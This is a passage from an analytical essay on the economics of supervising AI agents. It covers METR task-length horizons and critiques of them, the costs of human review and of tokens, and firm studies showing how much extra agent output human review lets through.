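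METR's success rates also don't distinguish between kinds of failure. An agent that stops and reports that it is stuck wastes some of a firm's time, while one that delivers a plausible wrong answer can cause the whole failure loss. The curve counts both as failures, but unsupervised work depends on the chance of no *unnoticed* error, which may be higher than the success rates in the table.

### How much of the trend survives the statistical objections

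METR's own March note is the most thorough critique of the horizons. METR had just corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated recent models' 50% horizons by up to about a quarter. In the note, METR tests other reasonable choices, most of which lower recent models' 50% horizons and raise their 80% horizons.

Counting Opus 4.6's few failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes would, oddly, lower its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, while nearly doubling its 80% horizon to over two hours. Those failures flatten the curve of success rate against task length, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at longer task lengths and 80% at shorter ones. Using other plausible curve shapes lowers recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raises 80% horizons by up to 100%.

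The choice of tasks matters even more, often doubling or halving the measured horizon. Leaving out the tasks that METR has made public cuts Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over 7, almost entirely because of a few optimisation problems that it did very well on. The estimates of how long tasks take humans are also rough. About 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of three of the task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses fall within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest estimates are likely to be the ones whose length was overestimated, and correcting for this might reduce Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25 to 40%.

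Nguyen and Fithian question whether equal proportional increases in the horizon mean equal progress. They estimate from the data, rather than assume, how difficulty for an AI rises with human time, and find that it barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their estimates predict unseen results better than METR's on all twelve measures they tried. They don't dispute the exponential growth, but they see no reason to expect a straight-line relationship between difficulty and human time for longer tasks when existing tasks don't follow one.

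Estimates of the 99% horizon run from 1 minute to 35, and much of that range lies on that flat stretch, where tasks of 3 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for an agent. The difference between the columns is therefore smaller than it looks, and a modest improvement could quickly move the 99% horizon across the whole stretch.

In the third check, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. Counting failed human attempts raises them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias that could make the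 doubling time wrong as well.

In forecasting when agents can work alone, an error in the level matters much less than the steepness of the curve. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 shifts the forecast by just over four months, while the steepness can move the date for 99% reliability at 40 hours from 22 months away to 40 months away. The objections cast doubt on the exact figures, but not on the rapid growth on this kind of task or the large gap between the 50% horizon and any horizon at which a firm would stop checking the work.

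### Work that needs judgment

These objections all concern tasks that a program can score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising reporting by MIT Technology Review, links the rapid gains to the training method. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good results, and it works well in coding and mathematics because a program can check the answer at once. It is harder to use where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

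METR's November update tested some work of this kind. Models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. They have still improved at designing tests. METR placed models "clearly below the bar" a year earlier and now places newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", though Faisal reports that no model cleared it. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to stay hard to establish, so there is no doubling time to extrapolate.

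The gap also appears in ordinary work at AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that agents could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the priorities and judged which results to pursue. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), published after a second *Research acceleration* report in November, gave success rates for agents working without human help. They succeeded at 46% of research tasks of two to four hours and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

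An agent with a 40-hour horizon should complete roughly 82 to 95% of three-hour tasks, depending on the column used in the table above. The 46% is far below that range. The agents at OpenAI may have used a different model from the one METR tested, but no likely difference between models explains a gap this large.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) puts the gap much higher. METR's trend would predict an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September. Naam compares this with the 80% horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google and finds it 133 times too long for OpenAI and 177 times too long for Google, which implies real horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. However, the 26.7 hours was extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, rather than measured by METR. It also doesn't fit well with a 50% horizon of 40 hours two months later.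 With the 4 to 7 hours that METR's measured ratios imply at 80%, the gap at OpenAI would be roughly 20- to 35-fold. When Naam matches the comparison to particular models, the gap is 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google.

Some of the remaining gap may come from the tasks themselves. Naam considers the objection that employees sometimes assign impossible jobs. If 15% of jobs were impossible, for example, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, which would drastically shorten the measured horizon of even a very good agent. But impossible requests are part of real work, and an unsupervised agent has to recognise them.

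Other evidence supports this. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. METR found earlier that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they do much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it. It also found similar exponential trends in task length in other fields, though the lengths themselves differed greatly. Task length may not be the right measure in those fields. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues in which the time a task takes humans was a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

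When a firm needs a year to learn whether a strategy or a hire was any good, it can't count 299 successes, so it has no error rate to put into the break-even rule. Low reliability is a reason to keep a person in charge, but a reviewer who also can't tell a good plan from a bad one catches few errors, which makes the check less valuable. In such work, accountability and habit may decide whether a person stays in charge long before anyone has the data.

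### What a longer task does to review

A reviewer has more to read after a 40-hour task than after a 40-minute one, and has to reconstruct more of what happened. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system. Each fix reveals problems that a reviewer who arrives at the end won't understand, because they don't know what has already been tried.

Longer tasks also delay the discovery of errors. In the half-life model, an agent that fails a 40-hour task makes its fatal mistake after about 18 hours on average. The remaining 22 hours of work build on that mistake, and a reviewer who sees only the finished result has to reject all of it.

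The obvious remedy is a checkpoint, where a person reviews the work so far before the agent continues. The illustration below uses a 40-hour task and an agent with a 40-hour half-life. The reviewer catches every error, and the agent then redoes the work since the last approved checkpoint until it succeeds. In one column, each review takes 10% of the time a person would need to do that stretch of work. In the other, each review takes four hours, however short the stretch, because the reviewer has to understand the whole project each time.

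| Checks, evenly spaced | Agent's work, in human-equivalent hours | Review hours, if proportional to length | Review hours, if 4 per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (at the end) | 80 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 57 | 5.7 | 11.3 |
| 4 | 48 | 4.8 | 19.0 |
| 8 | 44 | 4.4 | 34.9 |

Checkpoints always reduce the agent's wasted work, which matters more when long runs are expensive, but they save the reviewer time only if a short stretch is quicker to check than a long one. The table is optimistic because METR found that agents fail some tasks every time, and on those tasks the reviewer would have to do the stretch by hand. With an early checkpoint, the reviewer would at least discover this after five or ten hours instead of forty.

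It is unclear whether review time grows in proportion to task length. GDPval gives only an average review time, which can't show how review changes as tasks get longer. Some long work can be checked quickly, for example by running a program against a set of tests or confirming that a ledger balances. Other work gets harder to check faster than it gets longer, because the parts have to agree with each other and the number of pairs to compare grows roughly with the square of the number of parts.

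With a perfect model, the two simplest assumptions about review time lead to very different results for a 40-hour task. If review stays at 27% of the expert's time, it takes almost 11 hours. The supervisory span then stays at 3.7 and the autonomy-dependent share of the labour saving at 27%, however long the tasks become. If review stays at GDPval's 109 minutes, the span rises to 22 and the share drops below 5%, so longer tasks would need less supervision per hour of work.

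## What agents cost to run and who pays for checking them

Longer tasks take more computing as well as more review. GPT-5's average GDPval task cost about $0.76 to run and $86 to review, but those tasks would take an expert only about seven hours. Agents now attempt work that would take a person a week.

### Four ways of charging

Software developers mostly pay for AI models by the *token*, a unit of text about three quarters of an English word long. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists prices of $8 per million tokens the model reads and $40 per million it writes. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists the same prices for GPT-6.2 Astra. Both models cost 20% less per token than their previous versions, but the best models don't always get cheaper. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, it cost 2.5 times the promotional rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the cost-management firm CloudZero.

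Programming agents have no price per finished program. Claude Code users either pay for tokens or use up a subscription's allowance. Running Fable 5.2 up to 2.5 times faster costs double, at $16 per million input tokens and $80 per million output tokens.

A firm can also pay a fixed fee for each user, or *seat*. Yotta Labs' *GPT-6 Astra Price* (2026) lists the two ChatGPT Pro plans that include GPT-6 Astra at $100 and $200, with a cap on messages. OpenAI charges $0.05 per active minute, or $3 an hour, for its voice model GPT-Live. Some customer-support agents cost a set amount per resolved case. In 2025, the software company Intercom charged $0.99 for each case its agent Fin resolved.

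| Unit of sale | Who pays for a failed run | Who pays for checking |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Buyer | Buyer |
| Seat | Seller pays for the computing, buyer loses part of the allowance | Buyer |
| Time | Buyer | Buyer |
| Outcome | Seller, if someone notices the failure | Buyer, or the buyer's customers |

Outcome pricing depends on how the contract defines success. Intercom counted a case as resolved if the customer confirmed that the answer helped, or left without asking for more help. A case could therefore count as resolved even if the customer left with a wrong answer. The buyer could have an employee check each answer before it is sent, but a three-minute check at $20 an hour costs $1, which would double the price of a case. With that added cost, support agents make sense mainly when they run unsupervised, which leaves customers to find the errors.

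### The cost of an accepted result

If every attempt has the same chance of success, a buyer who keeps trying needs 1 ÷ success rate attempts on average, and pays for both the run and the review each time:

**cost per accepted result = (run cost + review cost) ÷ success rate**

Outcome pricing moves only the cost of running the agent to the seller. For each successful task, a buyer who reviews every attempt still pays the seller's price plus the review cost per attempt divided by the success rate. With GDPval's review cost of $86 and a success rate of 70%, review alone comes to $123 per success.

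Halving the price of GPT-5's run, from $0.76 to $0.38, would have halved the cost of an unsupervised attempt but lowered the cost of a supervised one by only 0.4%, from $86.76 to $86.38. The supervised attempt would then have cost 227 times as much as the unsupervised one, up from 114 times.

The dollar gap stays at $86, however, so the autonomy-dependent share stays at 24% if demand is fixed. Cheaper agents raise the share only if buyers buy more when prices fall. For a perfect model and an elasticity of 1, halving the run cost raises the share from 77% to 79%, and cutting the cost by 99% raises the share to 87%.

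A higher success rate helps buyers who review the work far more than a lower price does. On the Remote Labor Index, a test of freelance projects, Anthropic reports success rates of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and 17.9% for Fable 5.1. Suppose these rates apply to a job where each review costs $86, and a run costs $6.25 with the older model and $5 with the newer one. The cost per accepted result would fall from $515 to $220, while the price cut alone would lower it by only $7. GDPval's figure for an expert is $361, so the older model would cost the buyer more than the expert and the newer one would cost less.

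### When the run costs more than the review

The buyer pays for both the agent's run and the review on every attempt, so the success rate doesn't affect which costs more. For GDPval's average task, the run costs more than the review once it exceeds $86, or about $12.80 per hour of human-equivalent work.

Some agents may already have cost more than human workers in 2025. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* takes hourly costs from a METR chart that plots each model's time horizon against the money available per task. At the cheapest point on each model's curve, an hour of human-equivalent work cost between $0.40 (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and $40 (OpenAI's o3). Costs rose steeply near a model's limit. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, the same as a human engineer. About half of its runs fail at two hours, so each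 success costs $480 before any review, compared with $240 for the engineer.

If review takes 27% of the time a person would need to do the work, as in GDPval, an engineer's review costs about $32 per hour of human work replaced. By Ord's figures, GPT-5's run cost per hour of that work exceeds $32 once tasks reach a length somewhere between 45 minutes and two hours.

Ord's figures are probably too high. METR had estimated the OpenAI models' costs from those of an earlier model, o1, and Ord suspects that the true costs were several times lower. The chart also shows a spending limit rather than the cost of a typical task. Raising the limit lengthens the horizon partly by letting the agent finish some tasks much longer than the horizon, so dividing the limit by the horizon overstates the hourly cost.

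*More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers 289 software and cybersecurity tasks and records the fewest tokens that any agent needed to solve each. Token use rose less steeply here, in proportion to the time a human would need or slightly more slowly. No model could complete a simulated cyberattack that would take an expert about 20 hours with fewer than 30 million tokens.

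Both findings can be true, because Ord's figures describe a single model near the limit of what it can do, while AISI's describe the cheapest success by any model. A task may be very expensive for the first agent that can do it and cheap for later ones. AISI's data also leave out tasks that no agent solved, which may have needed far more tokens.

AISI also gives a rule of thumb that implies much faster growth, with thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. A working week is 40 times as long as an hour, but the token count rises about a thousandfold. AISI cites an Epoch AI test in which a model used up to a billion tokens on rebuilding software, a job that would have taken an engineer weeks.

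Token counts are hard to convert into dollars because agents reread so much text. Oz's *How to Cut Claude Token Costs* explains that an agent sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step, so the bill grows with the square of the session's length. Sellers offset this by discounting text the model has recently processed. With Fable 5.2, such text costs $0.20 per million tokens instead of $8.

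For example, a session might have 100 steps that each add 2,000 tokens, 500 of them written by the model. It would cost about $82 at Fable 5.2's full prices and about $5 with the discount, ignoring any charge for storing the text. Doubling the number of steps would multiply the full-price cost by 3.9 and the discounted cost by 2.8.

The shorter session costs about $0.50 per million tokens, including rereading. This fits with *Recent Frontier Models Scale Successfully with Massive Inference Budgets*, which reports that runs cost about $10 on average, and at most $60, for cybersecurity tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens.

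The next table applies a price of $0.50 per million tokens to AISI's figures. The low estimate for a 40-hour task doubles the figure for the 20-hour cyberattack, and the high estimate follows the rule of thumb. Review costs the same per hour as in GDPval, and review time either grows with the length of the task or stays at 109 minutes.

| Task | Tokens | Run cost | Review cost, if proportional | Review cost, if fixed |
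|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7 hours | 10 million | $5 | $86 | $86 |
| 20 hours | 30 million | $15 | $255 | $86 |
| 40 hours, low estimate | 60 million | $30 | $511 | $86 |
| 40 hours, high estimate | 1 billion | $500 | $511 | $86 |

Reviewing a day's work still costs far more than running the agent. For a week's work, which costs more depends on which token estimate is right and whether the result is quick to check. If the run costs $500 and the review $86, halving the price of tokens lowers the total cost of supervised operation by 43%.

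Expensive runs also change how much of the gain depends on unsupervised operation. The illustration below assumes a perfect model and a 40-hour task that costs $2,144 at GDPval's wages.

| Run cost | Review cost | Share, fixed demand | Share, elasticity of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $86 | 4% | 32% |
| $30 | $511 | 24% | 68% |
| $500 | $86 | 5% | 11% |
| $500 | $511 | 31% | 48% |

If demand is fixed, a high running cost slightly raises the share of value that depends on unsupervised operation, because the same review cost comes out of a smaller gain. If demand grows as the price falls, a high running cost lowers that share considerably, because removing the reviewer no longer makes the work almost free and so adds less demand.

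When agents do research, their experiments also cost money. METR (2026) had agents work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in the least time. Experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, though METR thinks a better setup would spend much less. If experiments make up 80% of a run's cost, halving the price of tokens lowers the total by only 10%.

METR also estimated the *expenditure horizon*, the budget below which an agent achieves more improvement than people would for the same money. Human contributors need roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1% improvement. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did, but even the best horizon was only about $3,000. Above that budget, people are better value than the agent even without the cost of reviewing its work.

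High review costs can also justify spending more on the run. In the same summary of cybersecurity tests, success on a hard task rose from 5% with 2 million tokens to 30% with 50 million. At $0.50 per million tokens, the run cost goes from $1 to $25. If each attempt needed an $86 review, the cost per accepted result would fall from $1,740 to $370. A buyer who pays for reviews should therefore often choose the more expensive run, as long as it succeeds often enough to save on them.

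### What prices can and can't reveal

OpenAI and Anthropic each charge the same price per token whether or not anyone checks the result, so their prices don't reflect the value of removing the check. If an agent did GDPval's average task perfectly, a buyer who reviews the work would pay up to $275 for the run, and one who doesn't would pay up to $361. If the run costs about $5, both buyers keep most of the value, and the seller's revenue doesn't show how much either gained. If Anthropic's sample of agent actions is typical, sales figures also reflect mostly supervised use.

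OpenAI discounts GPT-6.2 Astra's token prices by 30% for background requests that can wait up to two hours, and by 40% for those that can wait up to eight. Buyers who pay double for fast responses presumably have someone waiting or a deadline to meet. A firm whose reviewer won't look at the work until morning can take the 40% discount, but that saves only $2 on a run that costs $5 and another $86 to review.

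Prices charged per outcome are better evidence about unsupervised work. A firm that pays $0.99 per resolved support case and doesn't check the answers evidently expects those cases to be worth at least that much on average, even counting the wrong answers. But the price is only a lower bound on their value to the firm, and it leaves out losses to the firm's customers.

Prices for the same work sold with and without a human check would be more informative. The discount buyers demanded for unchecked work would show how much they value the check, including the errors they expect it to catch. The comparison would still leave out work that nobody buys today because the reviewed version costs too much.

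## What human review costs in firms that use agents

Firms that already use agents have records of what happens when agents produce more work than people can check. These records cover actual use, whereas GDPval's 109 minutes of review came from a test, and the value of a check can't be inferred from the prices of agents. Most of the evidence comes from software development, where agents are common and the tools log every step.

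Developers save their work in small batches called *commits*. When they finish a piece of work, they open a *pull request*, which proposes a change to the shared code. A colleague usually reads it, sometimes asks for revisions, and approves it. Somebody then merges the change into the shared code, and users get it in a later *release*. Agents speed up the early steps most, so the economic gain depends on *pass-through*, the share of a productivity gain in one step that appears in the final output. If agents double the amount of code a firm writes and the firm ships 20% more software, pass-through is 20%.

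### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized business software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Because developers started using AI at different times, the researchers measured how each developer's output changed after starting, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months.

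The average developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Some of that increase would have happened without AI, and the main estimate of AI's effect is 46%. Other methods put the average effect of adoption between about 14% and 42%. The developers don't seem to have split up their work to meet the target, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

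The company was growing too, so the total number of pull requests tripled, while the number of people reviewing them rose by only half. Review changed a lot as a result:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same developer in the same month.

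These figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the extra output depended on less review. Suppose that reviewers could not have done more and that the company had kept its old rates of review. Total pull requests could then have grown only as fast as reviewed ones. Pull requests per developer rose 109%, while those with any human review rose 60% and those with a written comment rose 13%. So about 45% of the extra pull requests depended on relaxing review if an approval without a comment counts as review, and about 88% did if only a review with a written comment counts. Both figures are probably too high, because the company could have moved people from writing code to reviewing it.

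The reviewers' time was also expensive compared with the agents. By April 2026 the company was spending $856 per developer per month on Claude Code, or about $19 per pull request. At $120 an hour, the rate in Ord's comparison, ten minutes of an engineer's time costs $20.

### How much of the gain reaches users

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracks the gain into later stages of software production. It covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, between 2022 and 2026. It matches each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately.

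The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until the task is finished. The table gives the combined effect of adopting all three.

| Measure | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

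Commits rose 180%, but releases rose only 30%, a sixth as much. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between these two inputs, a measure of how easily one can replace the other. At zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

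To see how restrictive 0.25 is, take a single stage with equal weights, as an illustration:

**output = (½ × X<sup>−3</sup> + ½ × H<sup>−3</sup>)<sup>−1/3</sup>**

Here *X* is the input from the previous stage, *H* is human effort, and both start at 1. The exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25. If human effort stays fixed, doubling *X* raises output by 21% and raising it without limit adds only 26%, so cheaper or faster agents can't increase output by more than that. But Demirer and colleagues estimated the elasticity from work that people still finish, so we can't use it to predict what would happen if agents took over the later stages too.

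*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that review is the obstacle. It compares firms that adopted AI tools early with firms that adopted them late or never, using data on 300 million work events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. The data come from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams.

Agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. To measure final output, Chen and Stratton counted the tasks and projects that firms marked as finished in their tracking systems. Both rose slightly, but by too little to distinguish from zero, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12% from agents. The percentage increase in finished work was therefore at most about half the increase in pull requests. The finished tasks didn't get bigger either, judging by a model that predicts how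 long each would take an engineer. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and more changes needed revision.

He and colleagues found that pull requests doubled at one company, which is compatible with Chen and Stratton's finding of almost no extra output at 718 firms. He and colleagues measured output only up to the pull request, a stage where Demirer and colleagues also see a large gain. The single company was also unusually keen on AI and put no limit on its use, while Chen and Stratton average over everyone at a firm, including people who rarely use the tools. The firms may also have responded differently to the same shortage of reviewers. The single company let a third of its changes through without human review and kept merging, whereas reviews became slower at the firms Chen and Stratton studied.

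Studies disagree on whether AI-authored changes go through more rounds of revision. He et al. found that they did not, which suggests that the extra time came from reviewers taking longer to start the review or understand the code, rather than sending it back more often.

### Agents that wait for people

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), the company's study of its own staff, describes a workplace with far more agents per person. It reports that by August 2026 interactive agents worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. That figure excludes agents that run entirely on their own, according to the Chinese outlet 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*. As employees adopted the tools, output rose, including code per engineer, sales per representative and the number of contracts processed.

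However, agents in Claude sessions spend about 80% of the elapsed time waiting for a person's input, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*. If the agents never had to wait for input, they could do up to five times as much work in the same sessions.

The 80% includes both the time users spend reviewing an agent's work and the time the agent waits for them to start, so it doesn't measure the cost of supervision. Suppose an agent works for 12 minutes, waits 43 minutes while its user is in a meeting, and then waits another 5 while the user reads the result. It has been idle 80% of the time, but the review took five minutes. Waiting costs little when the firm pays by the token, because an idle agent uses none. The delay matters if it holds up something valuable. Hochstein (2026), a software engineer, points out in *Anthropic and the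 changing nature of work* that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

Wilmers and colleagues calculate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. They evidently don't read it all, though a proper check would require at least that. Instead, they build tools to keep track of their agents and monitor the results. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the share of interactive sessions spent on this "meta-work" rose from 10% to 22%. This time also goes to supervision, but a firm that counted only the minutes spent on finished work would miss it.

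The six-to-one ratio does not measure supervisory span, because employees do much more than check and repair agents' work, and an agent often does an hour of human work in much less than an hour. The true span at Anthropic could be well above six, but it could also be lower if much of the agents' work is wasted.

### How much of the loss comes from review

Low pass-through has several causes, and removing the reviewer would fix only one of them. By Demirer and colleagues' figures, the multiplier falls from 17.3 for lines of code to 2.8 for commits, a factor of 6.2. Most of the shrinkage therefore happens before a colleague sees the code, perhaps because AI writes long-winded code or developers throw much of it away. The multiplier shrinks by a further factor of 1.9 between pull requests and releases, where review takes place.

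Testing, deployment and decisions about what to ship also fall in that stretch. The 30% may be too low, because a team that puts twice as many changes into each monthly release doubles its output without making more releases.

There may be no demand for some of this software. Demirer and colleagues studied four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not increased in any of the four, and a growing share of new apps attract almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. Either way, releasing them faster would add little value.

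Some of the extra work also has little value. In an earlier survey of 132 engineers and researchers, Anthropic (2025) found that 27% of respondents' work with Claude would not have been done otherwise. This included useful but minor jobs such as dashboards and small fixes. People would be right to leave such jobs in the review queue when something more important comes along.

Coordination and old habits also slow firms down. Anthropic's median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago, although the company's growth explains part of the increase. At He's company, AI raised output by 44% in code started since 2022 and by a statistically uncertain 12% in older code. People at 58 companies interviewed for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) said that the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles and workplaces. Dropping a review step may therefore gain less in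 an unchanged process than in one designed around agents.

The next table illustrates the most that removing review could have added to output. The estimates assume that only review holds back work after a pull request, and that without it every extra pull request would have become useful output.

| Data | Gain with review | Gain without review | Autonomy-dependent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Stratton | 0 to 12% | 23% | 48 to 100% |
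| Demirer and colleagues | 30% | 150% | 80% |

The assumption is surely false, so the true shares are lower, perhaps much lower. If review accounts for half of the missing gain in Demirer's data, removing it would raise the gain from 30% to 90%, and the share would be 67%. If review accounts for a tenth, the share would be 29%. That loss is still substantial, but it is measured in releases. If users ignore the extra software, it could be worth close to nothing with or without a reviewer.

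Review could also become less of an obstacle while people stay in charge, because better code needs less revision. Eastwood writes in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers expect better AI to ease the bottlenecks.

### Checks that catch little

A check takes time whether or not it finds anything. Suppose that one change in twenty contains an error. A careful reviewer takes an hour per change and catches 80% of the errors, which comes to 25 hours of work for each error caught. A hurried reviewer takes ten minutes per change but catches only 5% of the errors, which comes to about 67 hours for each error caught. Changes also wait in a queue for the hurried reviewer, so the firm accepts a delay for almost no protection.

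Silent approvals may often be reviews of this kind, although a good reviewer also approves a good change without comment. He and colleagues could see whether a reviewer had written a comment, but not how carefully the reviewer had read the code.

Huang and colleagues, whose formula for delegated work appeared in the first section, show that small differences in how well people check can have large effects. In their model, a worker decides whether to hand a job to AI and how much effort to spend verifying the result. The worker has to do the checking, while the employer cares mostly about whether the job comes out right. At certain thresholds, a tiny difference in the ability to verify determines whether a rational worker checks the result.

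Take the same success rates as before, 75% for the worker and 65% for the AI. The dollar amounts here are an illustration. A correct result is worth $400 to the worker, doing the job by hand costs $100 of effort, and a check costs $40. A worker who finds an error redoes the job, so checking increases the worker's expected gain by

**0.35 × φ × (0.75 × $400 − $100) − $40**

where *φ* is the share of AI errors that the worker catches. This is positive only when *φ* exceeds 57%. A worker who would catch 58% of errors checks, and the job succeeds 80% of the time. Another who would catch 56% skips the check, and the job succeeds 65% of the time. Two percentage points of skill have turned into fifteen points of quality, although neither worker is lazy or careless.

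If a correct result is worth $800 to the employer, the employer would want anyone who catches more than 23% of errors to check the work. Workers who catch between 23% and 57% of errors skip checks that the employer would pay for. Ordering them to check may not help, because they can approve the work without reading it and the log will look the same.

Records from open-source projects also suggest that whether code gets reviewed depends on who submits it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines pull requests at 224 organisations that develop AI software. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappears after weighting by contributor. For the heaviest users of agents, however, the rate fell from about half in early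 2024, before they had agents, to below 30%. These users therefore already worked with less supervision than most before they had agents.

So far, lighter review has not led to an obvious rise in bad code. At He's company, the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change fell slightly. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), Anthropic compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who hadn't. The company found no difference in how often people deleted or reversed agent-written and human-written code. Jellyfish, describing an early version of Chen and Stratton's study, also says that code quality didn't seem to suffer.

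The reviews that disappeared may have been catching little, in which case firms lose almost nothing by dropping them. But reversals are a crude measure because they miss undiscovered security holes and code that will be hard to change in two years. A team that no longer reads its code may also take longer to notice problems. The results from He and colleagues therefore rule out a sudden drop in quality but leave open a slow one.

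### What nobody has tried

None of this evidence compares the same work with and without a human check. The closest case is the 32% of changes at He's company that no colleague reviewed, but a person may still have checked those, since the developer who submitted the change may have read it closely. An automated reviewer had usually looked at it too, so the company had not simply removed the human reviewer. The company may also have waived review mainly for changes that looked safe.

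People are just as selective about what they delegate. In Anthropic's 2025 survey, more than half of respondents said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work, and in interviews they described handing over jobs that were easy to check or where mistakes mattered little. Review costs measured on those jobs will understate the cost of reviewing other work. Models have improved greatly since then, so the one-fifth figure is out of date, but people presumably still delegate the easy-to-check work first.

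Software teams can also test a change automatically and reverse it within minutes, which is impossible with a medical decision or a report that a lender has already relied on. Other kinds of work may therefore need more checking per hour of output, and may benefit more from that checking.

A firm could settle part of the question by randomly assigning changes to human review or no review, keeping everything else the same, and counting the serious errors that reached users. If 1% of unreviewed changes contained a serious error and review caught 80% of them, about 1,500 changes in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. He's company produced about 7,000 pull requests a month on average, so it could have run this trial in two weeks.

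To study the rare, very expensive errors, the same trial would need nearly 300,000 changes if one change in 10,000 contained such an error. That is more than the company's developers submitted in the 28 months.

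## Ways for one person to supervise more agents

A person who reads every result can approve at most 3.7 GDPval tasks in the time it takes to do one by hand. To supervise more tasks than that, people can check a sample of the results, step in only when the agent asks for help, or leave the checking to a program or another AI. Each method lets through some errors that a full review would catch.

### Checking a sample

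If a reviewer reads one result in five, chosen at random, each review still takes 109 minutes, but review time averages only 21.8 minutes per completed task. If the agent's work needs almost no repair, the supervisory span rises to 404 ÷ 21.8, or about 18.5.

The other four results take effect without anyone reading them. The table below shows the consequences for a reviewer who catches 80% of the errors in the work they read.

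| Share of results checked | Supervisory span | Share of all errors caught | Errors that take effect before the first catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.7 | 80% | 0.25 |
| 1 in 2 | 7.4 | 40% | 1.5 |
| 1 in 5 | 18.5 | 16% | 5.25 |
| 1 in 10 | 37 | 8% | 11.5 |
| 1 in 100 | 371 | 0.8% | 124 |

The last column shows the average number of bad results that go out before the reviewer first catches one. It equals 1 ÷ (*s* × *d*) − 1, where *s* is the share of results checked and *d* is the share of errors that the reviewer detects in them, so it doesn't depend on how often the agent fails. For example, a reviewer who reads one result in five makes the first catch after about 125 tasks if the agent gets one in twenty wrong, and after about 3,100 tasks if it gets one in 500 wrong, but about five bad results have gone out by then in both cases.

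Sampling is worthwhile because a firm that finds an error can stop the agent, fix the cause and go back over recent work, so one check can prevent many errors. Without those steps, if checking every result costs more than the errors it prevents, checking a fifth of them does too. The firm must still be able to absorb the first five errors.

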